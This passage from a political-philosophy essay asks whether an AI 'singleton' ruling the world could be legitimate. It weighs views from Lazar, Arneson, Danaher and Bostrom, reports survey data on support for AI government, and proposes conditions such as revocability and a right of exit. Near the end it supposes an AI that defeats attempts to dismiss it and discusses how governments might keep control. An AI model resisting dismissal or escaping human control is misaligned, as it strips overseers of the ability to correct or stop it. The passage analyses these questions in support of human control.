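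Those who govern therefore owe explanations to the whole community, as well as to the person a decision affects. The community gave them their power and has to be able to tell whether they are using it properly. Lazar holds that rulers must be able to explain a decision when asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but he doesn't require them to explain every decision.

If an AI divided a river between three countries, country C would need to know that the AI had multiplied the countries' gains together and what it had assumed each would get without a deal, but not the value of every number in the AI's network. C could then dispute those assumptions, provided someone had the power to change the result.

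### Judging a ruler by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends the opposite view, that a government's right to rule depends only on how well it rules. Democracy would then be a tool that people should replace if they find a better one. On this view, masters are bad because of what they usually do to people, so people would have little reason to object to a master who was certain to do no harm.

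Supporters of AI rule can add that the alternative is the world as it is now, rather than a well-run world democracy. The people of a small country already live with the risk that larger ones will start a nuclear war, a risk they never authorised anyone to impose. If an AI could remove that risk, they might reasonably care more about surviving than about procedure.

Suppose, for illustration, that rival states have a 20% chance of destroying civilisation this century, that a good singleton would reduce that to 1%, and that a bad singleton would be as terrible as the destruction. Building a singleton would then lower the total risk only if its chance of being bad was below about 19%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people most eager to build a singleton would probably choose optimistic ones.

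Danaher rejects the view that legitimacy depends only on results. If only accuracy mattered, a court could justifiably mistreat witnesses whenever that produced better evidence. Defenders of the view can reply that the witnesses' suffering is also a result, and Danaher admits that the line between a procedure and its results is blurred. He thinks both matter, and he takes the benefits of algorithms seriously. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials.

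Lazar also allows that a good enough end could justify power that nobody authorised, but only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. Even then, he says, the people who lost their say would have a legitimate complaint. If a treaty with human inspectors could prevent an arms race almost as well as an AI ruler, the exception wouldn't cover the AI.

The results view also has a practical weakness. If the AI supplies the figures on crime, hunger and war, people are relying on the ruler's account of its own success. Anyone who wanted reliable evidence would need independent auditors and a way to act on their findings. Arneson's supporters might therefore want many of the same safeguards as Lazar.

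### What people tell pollsters

Surveys of trust provide the strongest sign of public support for AI rule. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of online questions and discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. It also found that 55% trust chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that make them, even though those companies control what the chatbots do.

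Trusting a chatbot is different from thinking it would govern better. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, says 37% think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for almost the same question, but that may be the figure for trust, which is also 58%. The same organization's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly over three rounds in 2025 but was still only 36.6% in the ninth round.

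In that round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries more precisely what they wanted AI to do. It recruited them through an online panel, and 67% were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. In the autumn of 2025, Rasmussen Reports separately polled 1,496 likely American voters under 40 (*Toplines*, 2025).

| Possible role for an AI | Who answered | Result |
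|---|---|---|
| **Making community decisions on people's behalf** | Global Dialogues, ninth round | 3.7% chose this |
| **Helping people understand the issues while they decide** | Global Dialogues, ninth round | 49.7% chose this |
| **Deciding the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate than humans** | Global Dialogues, ninth round | 65.8% said never |
| **Controlling most public policy** | US likely voters under 40 | 41% for, 49% against |
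| **Determining the rights of individuals and families** | US likely voters under 40 | 36% for, 56% against |
| **Controlling the world's largest militaries** | US likely voters under 40 | 35% for, 56% against |

In the ninth round, about ten times as many people thought AI could make better decisions than politicians as wanted it to make community decisions for them. Many people evidently accept Estlund's distinction between knowing best and being in charge. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, not much more than the share who wanted AI to.

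The American figures look more favourable to AI, probably partly because of the wording. The policy question began by mentioning how many Americans are unhappy with their politicians, and the military question presented AI control as a way to reduce deaths in war. Neither question specified who would build the AI or who could switch it off. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports that 46% of the men supported AI control of policy, compared with 37% of the women.

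Support also depends on how much power the AI would share with humans. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people approved of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. In a German experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate, but judged AI more favourably when it supported a human official.

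IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported on a 2019 survey. Two years later, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* put support for giving parliamentary seats to algorithms at 51%. Support varied widely by country. According to NBC Washington, 75% of people in China and 59% in Italy were in favour, while 69% in the UK, 60% in the United States and 54% in Germany were against.

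Real voters have shown less interest. AI candidates in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan attracted more press coverage than votes, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. In Tama City, near Tokyo, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections.

People seem willing to have international institutions govern AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment conducted in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. Participants generally preferred public regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, though the strength of these preferences varied by country. This is support for human institutions controlling AI, which is nearly the opposite of rule by an AI.

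### Why a survey can't authorise anyone

Even 90% support in a survey wouldn't amount to consent. A homeowner who tells a pollster that she would consider selling her house hasn't agreed to sell it. She would first want to know the buyer and the price, and she would expect to sign a contract.

Lazar compares authorising a government to giving consent, and a poll lacks all three features he describes. People have to know what they are agreeing to, but no question described an actual system, its owner or its limits. The agreement has to be public so that everyone can recognise the new authority, but survey answers are anonymous. People must also be able to withdraw their agreement, but respondents who change their minds have no way to do so.

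A survey also adds up individual opinions, whereas a community authorises something collectively, through a procedure it accepts. If 75% of people in China would give seats in parliament to an AI, that might matter for how China is governed, but it can't authorise anyone to govern Britain, where 69% were against the idea. The British also never agreed to a combined count, in which China would have the deciding voice because it has far more people.

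Yudkowsky's method predicts people's answers instead of asking for them, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. A perfect prediction that everyone would agree after long reflection would be a very good reason to ask them, but they wouldn't have agreed yet.

### On what terms an AI might rule

Lazar holds that a community governed by an AI would have to authorise it through democratic procedures. No such procedure exists for the whole world. A referendum in each country could authorise the AI there, but countries that voted no would remain outside its authority. A coalition of democracies like the one Forethought envisages would have authority from its own citizens at most, and could offer everyone else only benefits and promises.

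People would also need to be able to challenge the AI's reasons for its decisions. Danaher and Estlund want the reasoning behind decisions to be open to those affected, and Lazar adds that people should be able to see the evidence against them and defend themselves. A complaints office run by the same AI wouldn't be much use to someone who thought the AI was wrong, so the office would need people who could understand the AI's reasoning and reverse its decisions.

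The power would also have to be revocable, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because an AI that could defeat every threat to its supremacy could also defeat an attempt to dismiss it. But Bostrom does allow a singleton's inhabitants to decide its goals, so the AI could be one part of a larger system, working much like a civil servant under people who had the final say.

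Forethought's time limit is a practical way to do this, though its effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose 20 governments oversee the AI and any decision needs 12 votes. Nine governments can then block any decision, so they can keep the AI in power if dismissing it takes a vote, or end its mandate if renewing it takes a vote. Requiring renewal protects people better from a bad AI, but it also lets nine governments shut down a good one in the middle of an arms race. Neither rule works if the AI can ignore the vote, so the governments would need physical control over its computers before it became powerful.

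The argument for a right of exit comes from Bostrom's list of what limits the damage a bad state can do. If people can leave for somewhere better, rulers have a reason to treat them well, and the rest of the world can compare those rulers with others. The right can't be complete, because a state that could leave the treaty whenever it wanted to race would restart the race. But regions could accept the AI's ban on certain weapons while refusing its authority over schools, courts and taxes, and people could move between regions.

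Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. But if the AI alone guaranteed that variety, people would still depend on its goodwill, like the servants of Pettit's kind master. To avoid this, those societies would need enough power of their own to keep their borders open and their laws different even when the AI disagreed.
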